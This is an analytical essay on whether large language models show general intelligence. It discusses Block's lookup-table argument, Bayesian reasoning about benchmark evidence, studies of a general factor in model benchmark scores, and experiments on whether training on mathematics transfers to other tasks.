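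Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made a similar case in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* in 2023, when the best models still got simple sums wrong. They were impressed by the range of topics, tasks and languages, and especially that a user could describe a task no engineer had planned for. One of their examples is a request for "equiantonyms", pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take". They also anticipated the objection that a machine might pass every test but work in the wrong way inside. They call this objection "prescriptive" because it demands that a system have an approved design as well as pass the test. They answer that a good test should be enough, and that if it isn't, critics should improve the test.

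### A table of ready-made answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block described a machine that could pass any such conversation test, however much the critics improved it. He was attacking the view that intelligence is just the ability to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.

The number of typed conversations that fit into an hour is enormous but finite, since people can type only so much in that time. In Block's thought experiment, a large team goes through them all, keeps those in which the second speaker always makes sense, perhaps by asking what his Aunt Bertha would say, and stores them on tape. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence from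 one of them.

The machine would be as sensible as Aunt Bertha for an hour, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, somebody on the team had already thought of it. The machine would even meet one of the standards in the *Nature* comment. Chen and colleagues say that to have a model of the world, a system only needs to be able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different, and the tape also contains sensible answers to such hypothetical questions.

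Block compares the machine with a man called Jones who plays two grandmasters at once. Jones repeats each grandmaster's moves against the other, so he plays brilliant chess on both boards without any skill of his own. Anyone who learns how he does it will stop thinking he's a genius. Block claims only that at least one way of producing sensible replies isn't intelligent, not that only human methods count. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, he says, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently from ours.

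Block thinks that if engineers gave a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own rather than its makers', just as a child's intelligence is its own whatever the parents contributed. Language models are harder to judge. One contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion thread about the *Nature* comment, wrote that the people whose work the software aggregates are intelligent and the software isn't. That description fits when a model repeats a passage it has memorised, but it fits less well when the model makes a pun that nobody had written.

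Almost everyone agrees with Block about the table, but McDermott (2013) disagrees in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. He supposes that scientists one day write a program that models a human mind. A second program, rather than a team of writers, could then turn it into a table. McDermott regards the table as an optimised version of the first program and argues that we should grant it whatever mental states we grant the original.

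This seems doubtful. Following a printout of a chess program's move for every possible position would produce equally good play without anyone considering an alternative. McDermott does have a point about where the conversation table came from. Such good conversation would be strong evidence of intelligence somewhere in the table's history, though not in the machine that reads it.

### Why no such table exists

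Suppose that a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and that a request is 100 tokens long, or about 75 English words. Any of the 50,000 tokens could stand at each position, so the number of possible requests is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = (5 × 10⁴)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

Most of these requests would be gibberish, and the table could leave them out, but it would still be too large. If ordinary text carries about three bits of information per token, there are some 2³⁰⁰, or 2 × 10⁹⁰, plausible texts of this length. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so that is about 20 billion texts for every atom. Block estimated 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations for a test lasting an hour.

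The computer scientist Stuart Shieber worked out how much information any region of space and time could store and transmit. His paper *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) reports that a memorising machine could pass a Turing test of a few seconds at most, which he does not consider a Turing test.

A language model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 200 gigabytes, which is far too small to hold a separate answer to every request. It must use methods that each cover many cases, so a pure lookup table can't explain what current models do.

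A system could still combine storage with simple methods. Block suggested a hybrid with a relatively small store of conversations and a set of tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program detected the word "father" and asked what else came to mind about him. Language models have certainly memorised some text, and we can't infer from the size of the table how crude their other methods are.

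The philosopher Tim Maudlin, replying to the *Nature* comment in the discussion at Daily Nous, grants that the table might be larger than the visible universe but calls this "beside the point". He argues that the table shows behaviour can't *define* intelligence, because a definition has to hold even in cases that could never occur. He is right, and the informal definition in the *Nature* comment fails as it stands. But an inference to the best explanation isn't a definition, and it doesn't have to rule out explanations that are physically impossible.

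Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the universe. He assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

### The switchboard

A more serious rival explanation would involve a machine that someone could build. One example is a switchboard connected to ten thousand separate devices, each as narrow as a pocket calculator. One device adds, one converts currencies, one translates French menus and one plays chess. The switchboard scans each request for keywords and connects the user to a single device. Like the calculator with ten thousand added functions, the system has breadth but no connections between its abilities. It might still do very well on a test made up of separate tasks.

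The switchboard fails when a request needs more than one device. If a diner asks for the price in pounds of the second-cheapest fish on a French menu, neither the translator nor the currency converter can produce the answer alone. Ten thousand devices form about 50 million pairs, far too many for engineers to build a separate device for each pair.

They could instead improve the switchboard so that it split the request into parts, sent each to the right device and combined the results. But then it would have to work out what the diner wanted, put the steps in order and notice if the answer made no sense. Most of the difficulty would have moved from the devices to the switchboard, and it would be reasonable to ask whether the switchboard understood the request.

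### Judging people and judging machines

Chen and colleagues think it unfair to demand more evidence from machines than from people. Maudlin, whose comment also appears at Leiter Reports, replies that we can apply the same standard to both while having different background information about them. We know another person has a human brain. We don't understand how brains produce intelligence, but we have good reason to think other people's brains do it in much the same way ours do.

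Maudlin compares this with buying fruit. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not for a shopper who knows that many people have been making convincing imitations. He would more readily credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence than a computer that behaved the same way, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

This is a good answer to the charge of bias. On the other side of the debate, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concede something similar about medical exams, as Chollet does about chess. We learn less from a model's pass than from a person's, because developers often tune a model to the exact types of question on the exam. Still, a shopper who hears about imitation apples should inspect the fruit more carefully, not conclude that all of it is fake. Maudlin also doesn't say how similar a machine's methods would have to be to ours,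 and Block's Martian example suggests that they may not have to be very similar.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that very different processes can produce similar behaviour, and they cite an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. People and models often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, whereas the models usually gave confident verdicts even if the uncertainty was explicit in the input. The experimenters found this difference by studying behaviour beyond the final verdicts, including confidence and the criteria behind each verdict. So the experiment is a stronger argument against crude behavioural tests than against behavioural tests in general.

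### Fool's gold and stage magic

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) argues that the argument's definition of intelligence is flawed, whatever the evidence shows. "Cognitive" tasks, he points out, often just means tasks that require intelligence, which would make the definition circular. He also finds it too broad. If a miner defined gold as a yellow metal, he could "prove" that pyrite, or fool's gold, was real gold. Feser thinks intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. He sees skill in mathematics or science as a result of intelligence, not as intelligence itself.

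The charge of circularity is fair unless Chen and his co-authors explain "cognitive" in some other way. The miner's case helps Feser less. Prospectors needed better tests to tell gold from pyrite, and they found them long before any chemist could say what gold was. Gold flattens under a hammer, while pyrite shatters, and gold is much heavier for its size.

Feser's deeper objection is that there is no competition between explanations. We know that stage magicians don't perform real magic, however good the show is, because they use sleight of hand and illusion. Like Searle, he holds that computers respond only to the form of symbols, so he thinks more data can only make their simulation of intelligence more convincing.

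The comparison works for magic because nothing done by ordinary means would count as real magic. Intelligence is different, at least if human brains produce it by ordinary physical means. Feser rejects that view of human thought, so his position is consistent. Anyone who doesn't share his position needs another reason to think that form can never lead to meaning, usually Searle's Chinese Room argument, which is disputed.

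In *Turing cycles*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus objects more to the question in the *Nature* title than to the argument. He thinks that human-level intelligence is a mixed collection of abilities, and that the history of intelligence testing shows how easily people mistake such a collection for a single thing. The answer may therefore be yes in one sense and no in another.

If Magnus is right, it is a mistake to look for one cause called intelligence behind a long list of successes. But a tester can still ask whether a model understands a particular thing, such as multiplication or promising. Researchers can also investigate whether a machine's abilities have a common cause, and the answer may differ from the one for people.

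### Counting combinations

The switchboard breaks down on combinations of tasks. The computer scientists Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal used combinations to argue that language models do more than repeat their training text. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), they treat each piece of text as combining several skills, such as irony, metaphor and everyday physics. Under simplifying assumptions about how skills are spread across texts, a model that gets better at predicting text must also get better at combining skills. They estimate that scaling up a model about tenfold lets it combine twice as many skills equally well.

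Most of those combinations can't have occurred in the training text. The number of ways to choose five skills from a list of 1,000 is

(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 × 10¹²

or about 8 trillion. Meta said that it trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on more than 15 trillion tokens. That many tokens would make 150 billion passages of 100 tokens each. Even if every passage displayed a different set of five skills, they would cover less than 2% of the possible sets. A model that does well on a set chosen at random has therefore probably not copied an example of that set.

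Arora, Goyal and colleagues turned the idea into a test called Skill-Mix the same year. Testers pick some skills and a topic at random and ask the model for a few sentences that use all of them. In one example, GPT-4 had to write about duelling using a metaphor, a statistical argument, some everyday physics and a self-serving bias. It wrote a boast by a swordsman who could imagine losing only because of uneven ground. GPT-4 did reasonably well even with five skills, while most other models of the time struggled with more than two or three.

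In a follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), Haoyu Zhao and colleagues trained smaller models on texts that combined up to three skills. The models then improved at combining four or five skills.

The figure of 8 trillion can be misleading, though. Skill-Mix used about 100 skills, which form only about 75 million sets of five. Pairing each set with each of 100 topics gives 7.5 billion possible assignments, fewer than the number of passages in a large training corpus. A passage may also display more than five skills, and one that displays ten contains 252 different sets of five. A corpus full of such passages could in theory cover all 8 trillion sets, although real writing repeats popular combinations and would cover far fewer.

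So the results make it unlikely that GPT-4 was copying whole combinations of skills, but they are weaker evidence that it understood each one. A writer can put a passable syllogism into a boast without being able to say when syllogisms go wrong. Language models also did most of the grading, and they may have graded too leniently.

### Weighing the evidence

All these arguments depend on how likely a model would be to succeed *without* understanding. Bayes' rule makes this explicit:

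odds after the test = odds before × (chance of success with understanding / chance of success without it)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose that, before any test, someone puts the odds that a model has a functional understanding of multiplication at 1 to 4, or 0.25, which is a probability of 20%. The model then passes a test of ordinary textbook questions. A model that understood multiplication would have a 90% chance of passing, but one that had merely absorbed many worked examples would have a 75% chance. The ratio is 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2, so the odds rise only to 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3, a probability of 23%.

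Suppose the tester had instead set problems about an imaginary currency with unfamiliar rules. A model that understood multiplication might have only a 60% chance of passing this harder test, but one without understanding might have a 6% chance. A pass would then be 10 times as likely with understanding as without it, and would raise the odds that the model understood from 0.25 to 2.5, a probability of 71%.

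Chen and colleagues are right that evidence accumulates. Ten independent successes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, have a combined ratio of about 6.2 and would raise the odds from 0.25 to about 1.5. But if the training text contained the answers to all ten tests, someone who suspects this after the first success will expect the other nine, so those add very little. Even a thousand successes may be worth little more than one if the same alternative explanation could account for all of them.

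The critics' positions also fit this rule. The lookup table would pass every test of conversation, so no such test could count against it. We can dismiss it only because physics makes its initial probability practically zero. Maudlin starts with much higher odds for a person than for a computer, so he needs to see much less behaviour from a person to be convinced. Feser in effect starts with odds of zero for any computer, so no test result can change his mind, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero.

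The chance of success without understanding is the hardest number to estimate. Nobody knows how much a network could do with an immense store of shallow regularities alone, because the only systems that might show it are the language models whose understanding is in question. The rule can't give that number, but it does imply that testers should look for tasks on which the rival explanations predict failure.

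### What breadth has to include

A system that relies on stored answers should fail at new tasks, but it is hard to decide what counts as new. Quattrociocchi and colleagues recall a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them and could then do the same task with photographs they had never seen. Finding equiantonyms was probably a new task in 2023, but an essay explaining it has been online since then, and developers may have collected it as training text.

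Some contributors to Leiter Reports say that models can only interpolate, or fill in the gaps between examples they have seen. Another replies that with inputs as complex as text, almost any response to a new input counts as going beyond the examples. It is more useful for a tester to say whether the wording, the numbers or the rule itself has changed.

The switchboard can pass a test made up of new tasks of a single kind, because its adding device can add numbers that nobody has added before. To rule out the switchboard, a test needs new *combinations* of tasks in which one part depends on another, as the price in pounds depends on finding the right fish. If the parts are independent, the switchboard can do them one after another and put the results together. The tester should also choose the combinations at random, because the ones that come easily to mind are likely to be common in the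 training text.

A model could pass even this kind of test by using one method to multiply prices, another for recipes and a third for distances, with good rules for joining the results. If understanding multiplication means using one concept reliably across its cases, a model that understands it should use some of the same machinery in all three. Researchers can check this by changing the ability in one setting and seeing whether it changes in the others, or by examining the network directly.

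However, the shared mechanism has to be relevant to the subject. Block's machine searches the same tape whether the judge asks about long division or grief, but the search has nothing to do with either subject. For multiplication, the mechanism has to find the product of two quantities, whether they are crates or prices, including for pairs of numbers that never appeared together in training.

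## Do scores on different tasks rise together?

If a single mechanism underlies many of a language model's abilities, a model with a better version of it should do better on many tasks. Psychologists have looked for this pattern in people for more than a century. They usually use "general intelligence" to mean this correlation between abilities, not the number of abilities a person has.

### A fact about a population

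*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who observed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even very different ones. The average correlation between human ability tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means that a score on one test does not help predict the score on the other. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold. They summarise it with a single statistical dimension called the general factor, usually written *g*, which accounts for roughly half of the variation in people's scores. Researchers have reported similar factors in orangutans, dogs and mice.

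A tester can count the tasks a system can do by testing that system alone, but needs to test many different systems to find a general factor. If everybody in a town could do the same thousand things, but skill at one was no guide to skill at any other, the townspeople would have great breadth and no general factor. A group of people who do badly on every test can still have a strong general factor, provided that those who do slightly better on one test also do slightly better on the rest.

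A general factor can be found only where scores differ between systems, so a single calculator has none, and neither does a set of identical calculators. Definitions based on human ability profiles instead add up what one system can do.

### A cause or a summary

Spearman thought the correlations reflected something real, a kind of "mental energy". The psychologist Arthur Jensen later suggested it was the speed or efficiency of the brain's processing. There is respectable evidence for taking the general factor seriously. It predicts success at school and at work, and the general factors that psychologists extract from quite different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95.

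In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind contains 100 small, unrelated abilities, and every test draws equally on 50 of them. Two random tests will share about 25 abilities, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50 = 0.5, close to the human figure. A statistician would find a strong general factor in these scores, although nothing in the mind corresponds to it. This account also fits the other evidence, because two large sets of tests would each draw on nearly all of the 100 abilities, and so would most jobs.

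A newer theory, mutualism, holds that abilities start out separate and help each other grow, as reading and vocabulary do. Fourati takes the positive manifold to imply this kind of mutual reinforcement, but Thomson's example shows that the manifold can arise without it. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical regularity, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes it. Hardly anybody disputes the regularity, but whether a single capacity causes it remains in dispute. Finding the same regularity in language models' scores would therefore not show what causes it.

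### The first large sample of models

Scores on different tasks do rise together. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) used scores on 12 tests from the public records of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. The tests covered school mathematics, common sense, reading, and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. Many of the 3,862 models on the site were near-copies of one another, which could have inflated the correlations, so Ilić and Gignac reduced the sample to 591.

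All the correlations were positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. Both figures are higher than for people, partly because the tests were long and models don't get tired, which reduced the random error that lowers correlations. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also all verbal, and in people the verbal parts of the standard Wechsler scales correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, so most of the difference disappears when these are compared with the six shortest tests.

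Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower abilities beneath the general factor, as in human data. That model didn't fit, so they settled on the general factor and one smaller factor for reading and knowledge.

Gignac had argued earlier, with Eva Szodorai, that language models may show "artificial achievement" rather than intelligence, because a test of intelligence needs new problems and developers may have prepared a model for the ones it is given. In their study, Gignac and Ilić used the neutral term "artificial general ability" and left the question open. Krakauer says they concluded that the models show achievement, which is a stronger claim than they made. The correlations couldn't have settled the question, because marks in different school subjects also correlate, whether the pupils understood the lessons or crammed for the exams.

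### One dimension out of five

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, studied how the general factor changes as models improve. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models from February 2019 to December 2025. Developers rarely report every benchmark, so 58% of the cells in his table are empty. Eight benchmarks had enough overlap for comparison, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, with an average of 0.82.

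His main analysis used the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions). He applied principal component analysis, which first finds the weighted sum of the five scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This is the first component. The second captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. Each component's eigenvalue is the amount of variation it captures, in units where each benchmark contributes 1.

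Krakauer's eigenvalues are 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. They should add up to 5, one for each benchmark, but the published figures add up to 5.03, a discrepancy too small to matter here. The first component's share of the variation is

4.50 / 5.03 ≈ 0.89

or 90% if one divides by 5, the figure that Krakauer reports. The eigenvalues also give an effective dimensionality, which indicates how many independent dimensions the scores behave as if they had:

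(sum of eigenvalues)² / (sum of their squares)
= 5.03² / (4.50² + 0.35² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.03²)
= 25.30 / 20.39 ≈ 1.24

If scores on the five benchmarks were uncorrelated, every eigenvalue would be 1, the first component would have a share of 20% and the effective dimensionality would be 5. If they were perfectly correlated, the dimensionality would be 1. Five human tests that all correlated at 0.5 would have one eigenvalue of 3 and four of 0.5, which gives a share of 60% and a dimensionality of 2.5. By this measure, the models differ in little more than how well they do overall.

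The 90% is not directly comparable with the 66% that Ilić and Gignac found, because they used a different method. Factor analysis sets aside the part of each score that is specific to one test, such as the effect of an odd answer format, while principal component analysis includes it.

### A rise and a fall

Krakauer then divided the models into four periods and analysed each period separately. He used only four of the benchmarks, dropping GPQA Diamond because keeping it would have left him with fewer models.

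| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He interprets this as the general factor rising and then falling. In 2023 and early 2024, the leading companies were all training larger networks on more text, and their models improved at everything together. Then the companies began to specialise, some of them in models that reason at length before answering or that use tools.

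The drop to 64% is based on four models. Four points span at most three dimensions, so the first component must account for at least a third of the variation even when the tests are unrelated, and it usually accounts for much more. Krakauer says he can't test the 64% figure statistically and offers it only as a description.

His better evidence is a comparison of the two middle periods on all five benchmarks, where the share fell from 92% to 77%. But each of these figures comes from only seven models. His statistical test shows a general factor in both periods but doesn't show that it was weaker in the second. When he added the models one at a time in order of release and recalculated after each, the first component's share on four benchmarks never fell below 90%. He attributes this to the older models, which stay in the sample and mask the change.

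A decline in correlations could also result from scores nearing the maximum. By late 2024, leading models were getting nearly everything right on some of these benchmarks. When every model scores between 90 and 95, small chance differences determine their ranking, and correlations fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before. Krakauer notes that benchmarks become less useful for this kind of analysis as scores approach the ceiling, but he still treats the fall as a real divergence between models. He may be right, but a sample of fourteen models is too small to establish that.

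#### Do models trade one skill for another?

Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores, and seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative. He concludes that the general factor hides specialisation, so a model that gains at competition mathematics tends to lose at simple arithmetic problems.

However, the method produces most of this result by itself. All five benchmarks have nearly the same weight in the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average from its five scores. The differences that remain must add up to about zero for each model, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. For five tests with equal variation, this alone makes the average correlation −0.25, close to Krakauer's average of −0.24.

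Within the remainder, MATH and GPQA Diamond go together, as do GSM8K and HumanEval, which might reflect a mild difference between hard reasoning and routine execution. But his own test doesn't confirm a second dimension in any of the seven sets of models and benchmarks he could check.

### A wider set of benchmarks

Four or five benchmarks is a small sample, and three of Krakauer's involve mathematics or programming. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines a more varied set of 39 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical method, which places every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the two. This lets researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

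The evidence for a common dimension is how well a single number predicts the actual scores, since a procedure designed to produce one number will do so whatever the data look like. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a very good match between predicted and actual scores. In a principal component analysis of the same data, the first component explained about half of the variation. This is much less than Krakauer's 90% and close to the usual figure for people, so whether models have a stronger general factor than people seems to depend on which tests are analysed. The exact share is uncertain because Epoch AI had to fill many gaps in its table with estimates based on similar models.

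The second component was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at operating a computer over many steps, but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all from Anthropic's Claude family. Anthropic had focused on programming and computer use, which had apparently not made its models exceptional at mathematics.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared how more than a dozen benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If models' abilities in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, varied independently, the second figure would be close to zero.

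### Five devices in one box

Suppose a company sells five narrow devices in one box. The devices are like those behind the switchboard and have no parts in common. The company releases a new box every year for ten years. Its engineers improve each device by an average of 5 points a year on its own test, with random ups and downs of about 5 points.

The steady improvement gives the ten scores on each test a variance of about 206, and the random part adds 25. Only the improvement is common to all the devices, so any two tests correlate at about 206/231 ≈ 0.89. The first component then has a share of

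(1 + 4 × 0.89) / 5 ≈ 0.91

This is nearly the same as Krakauer's result, even though the devices have nothing in common except their release dates. Language models have improved in much the same way. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, which raises the correlations.

To correct for newer models being better, Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores on each benchmark over time and kept only the difference between each model's score and the line. The trend accounted for between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variation in scores. If the trend alone had produced the correlations, removing it would have made them vanish. Instead, all ten stayed positive, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the remaining variation. So the general factor in language models is not merely a result of newer models being better.

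But if the company sells a cheap box and a deluxe box in the same month, and every device in the deluxe box is better, the correlations will remain even after correcting for time. AI companies do the same thing when they release small and large versions of a model together.

#### Taking out size

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis (Kearns, 2026), corrects for model size instead. Kearns used 4,395 openly available models and 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark whose tasks range from tracking shuffled objects to detecting sarcasm. Before the correction, the average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then estimated each model's expected score on each task from its size and subtracted this from its actual score. The average correlation between the remainders was 0.48.

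Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size, but the evidence seems weaker than that. A correlation of 0.48 is about what psychologists find in people, and they don't consider it small. His main argument is that one dominant factor, with 72% of the shared variation, was replaced by two large ones, with 41% and 36%, when he included size in the statistical model. But he had also rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for slower progress near the top of a test. When he rescaled them without including size, he got almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The rescaling seems to have broken up the dominant factor, with little effect from size.

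His correction for the number of weights in a model is also far from complete, because two models of the same size may have learned from very different amounts of text. Many of the 4,395 models are probably variants of one another as well, since they share only 64 architectures.

It is debatable whether researchers should subtract the effect of size at all. Release date can't make a model more capable, but size might. If a larger network develops a better general ability, removing the effect of size removes part of what they are looking for. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between size and their general factor, with the biggest gains among smaller models, and compared it with the link between neuron density and mental ability in animals. A general ability in animals would still be real if it depended on their brains. In the deluxe box, however, a bigger budget buys five better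 devices and no general ability, yet the statistics are the same as when size improves a general ability.

### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI calls the two possibilities a "deep" world and a "contingent" world. In a deep world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves the model on all of them. In a contingent world, there are many separate abilities, and each takes separate work. Developers do the work for all of them because customers want models that can do everything, so benchmark scores look roughly the same as in a deep world.

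Shared training text makes it even harder to tell whether scores rise together because of one general ability. Most developers train their models on overlapping collections of text from the internet. A developer who gathers more of it, or cleans it better, will probably end up with a model that knows more law and more chemistry, even if knowing law is no help with chemistry. Developers also know the popular benchmarks and work to raise their scores on them, often on many at once. People who take tests, by contrast, are not designed to outscore earlier test-takers on a published list of tests.

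We would expect scores to rise together if models had a general ability, but also if they were bundles of separate tools that a developer upgraded at the same time. The correlations are about equally likely under either explanation, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. They do count against a bundle whose parts came from different makers with different budgets, but no leading language model was built that way.

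Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent world, partly because of the Claude models and partly because developers are spending heavily on training material for particular industries. They would need less of this material if every improvement carried over to other tasks by itself. Epoch AI admits that neither point is strong. A company might buy specialised material and find that it helped with other tasks too.

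It also suggests testing models on an unusual task that no developer has prepared for. If the scores still followed the general dimension, that would favour the deep world, since no developer would have worked on that task. But outsiders can't be sure what is unusual for a model without knowing its training text. A developer can test this more directly by training a model on one task alone and measuring how its scores on the others change.

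## Does learning one task help with others? Training experiments

Researchers can test whether a model's abilities are shared or separate by training it further on mathematics alone and comparing its chemistry scores before and after. The model's size, release date and original training text stay the same, so none of these can explain a change in the chemistry score.

If an AI system were a box of separate devices, improving the adder would leave the translator unchanged. If two tasks depend on a shared ability, training on one should improve the other, which researchers call transfer. Training on one task can also make a system worse at another, which is called interference. Interference is also evidence against separate devices, but it is weaker evidence than transfer. Most of a language model's weights take part in every task, so changing them for one task could easily harm performance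 on another but would rarely improve it by accident.

### Two early generalists

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) was trained only to predict text from web pages. It could attempt to summarize, translate and answer questions about a passage without separate training for any of these tasks, though the results were mostly modest. Web pages contain examples of such tasks, so this is not clear evidence that learning one task helps with another.

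*A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Its engineers turned every kind of data, including images and joint movements, into one long sequence of tokens. They trained Gato on 604 tasks, which shows that one network can learn many different tasks, but showing that learning to chat helped it stack blocks requires a comparison with networks trained on fewer of them.

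### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) made a comparison of this kind. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate correct worked solutions by a larger Qwen model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote 16 attempts at each problem, and training made the successful ones more likely. The scores are percentages.

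| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Health-care exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
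| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The model did better on all eight tests outside mathematics after reinforcement learning, but after imitation it did better on only two and worse on six. Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 existing models and found a similar split. In their detailed comparison, all nine models trained by imitation got worse at tasks that need little reasoning, while five of the six trained by reinforcement got better. Those models also differed in their training data, so the single-model experiment is better evidence of the training method's effect.

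Huan and colleagues summarise the results with an index, which is the average relative gain on other tests divided by the average relative gain in mathematics, multiplied by 100. For the reinforcement model, these gains were 0.52 on the last four tests in the table and 1.76 in mathematics, which gives an index of about 29. But most of the 0.52 comes from CoQA, where a rise from 10.0 to 28.2 counts as a gain of 182%. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5. Averaging relative gains gives a lot of weight to tests on which the model started with a very low score.

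A very low starting score may also have little to do with ability. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model on the same collection of problems. Reinforcement learning raised its planning score from 54.3% to 66.1%. The final score is almost the same as in the earlier study, but the gain is 12 points instead of 55. Blind guessing among four options would give 25%, so the earlier starting score of 10.7% suggests that the untrained model often failed to give its answer in a form the scoring software could read.

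Some of the smaller gains didn't reappear in the newer study, where the model got worse at following instructions (from 66.2% to 59.6%) and at spotting false answers (from 35.8% to 29.1%). Programming improved again, from 29.4% to 35.3%, and its starting score was almost the same in both studies. This is probably the best evidence of transfer in either study.

Cheng and colleagues also trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same problems. On eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, the two models moved in opposite directions, although some of the changes were tiny. On a test of software tool use, for example, Qwen fell from 30.9% to 22.7% and Gemma rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. Gemma had gained only two points on MATH500, so it may have learned little that could transfer. Even so, how much training on mathematics helps with other tasks depends on the model as well as the subject.

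### Which subjects help which

*When Domains Interact* (2026) reports an experiment in which a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, was trained by reinforcement learning on one of four subjects. Its MATH500 score rose by about 20 points whichever subject it was trained on. Its score on a logic test rose from 21% to 98% after training on logic, but only to 30% after training on mathematics.

The even rise in mathematics may not show transfer. If practising another subject helps with mathematics as much as practising mathematics does, the model probably didn't learn much mathematics from either. More likely, the practice got it to use what it already knew from pretraining, or to finish its answers properly. The logic result looks more like learning, and little of that ability came from practising mathematics.

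A planning experiment found even less transfer. In *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026), a system had to predict how an action would change a described situation. After training on eight kinds of planning problem, it scored 9.2% on a ninth, compared with 4.2% for an untrained system. The one notable exception was a system trained on ferry problems, which scored 22.3% on logistics problems, perhaps because both involve moving things.

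Researchers can also look for help and interference in a single training step. For each task, some small change to the weights would improve performance fastest. We can write this change as a list with one number per weight. If the list is a for mathematics and b for programming, a small step of size s along a changes performance in programming by about

s × (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …)

Two separate devices share no weights, so every product contains a zero and the sum is zero. In a toy network with two shared weights, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 12 + 12 = 24, so practising one task helps with the other. The lists (3, 4) and (−4, 1) give −12 + 4 = −8, so practising one task worsens performance on the other. Dividing the sum by the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors gives the cosine, which lies between −1 and 1 and is 0.96 for the helpful pair and about −0.39 for the harmful one.

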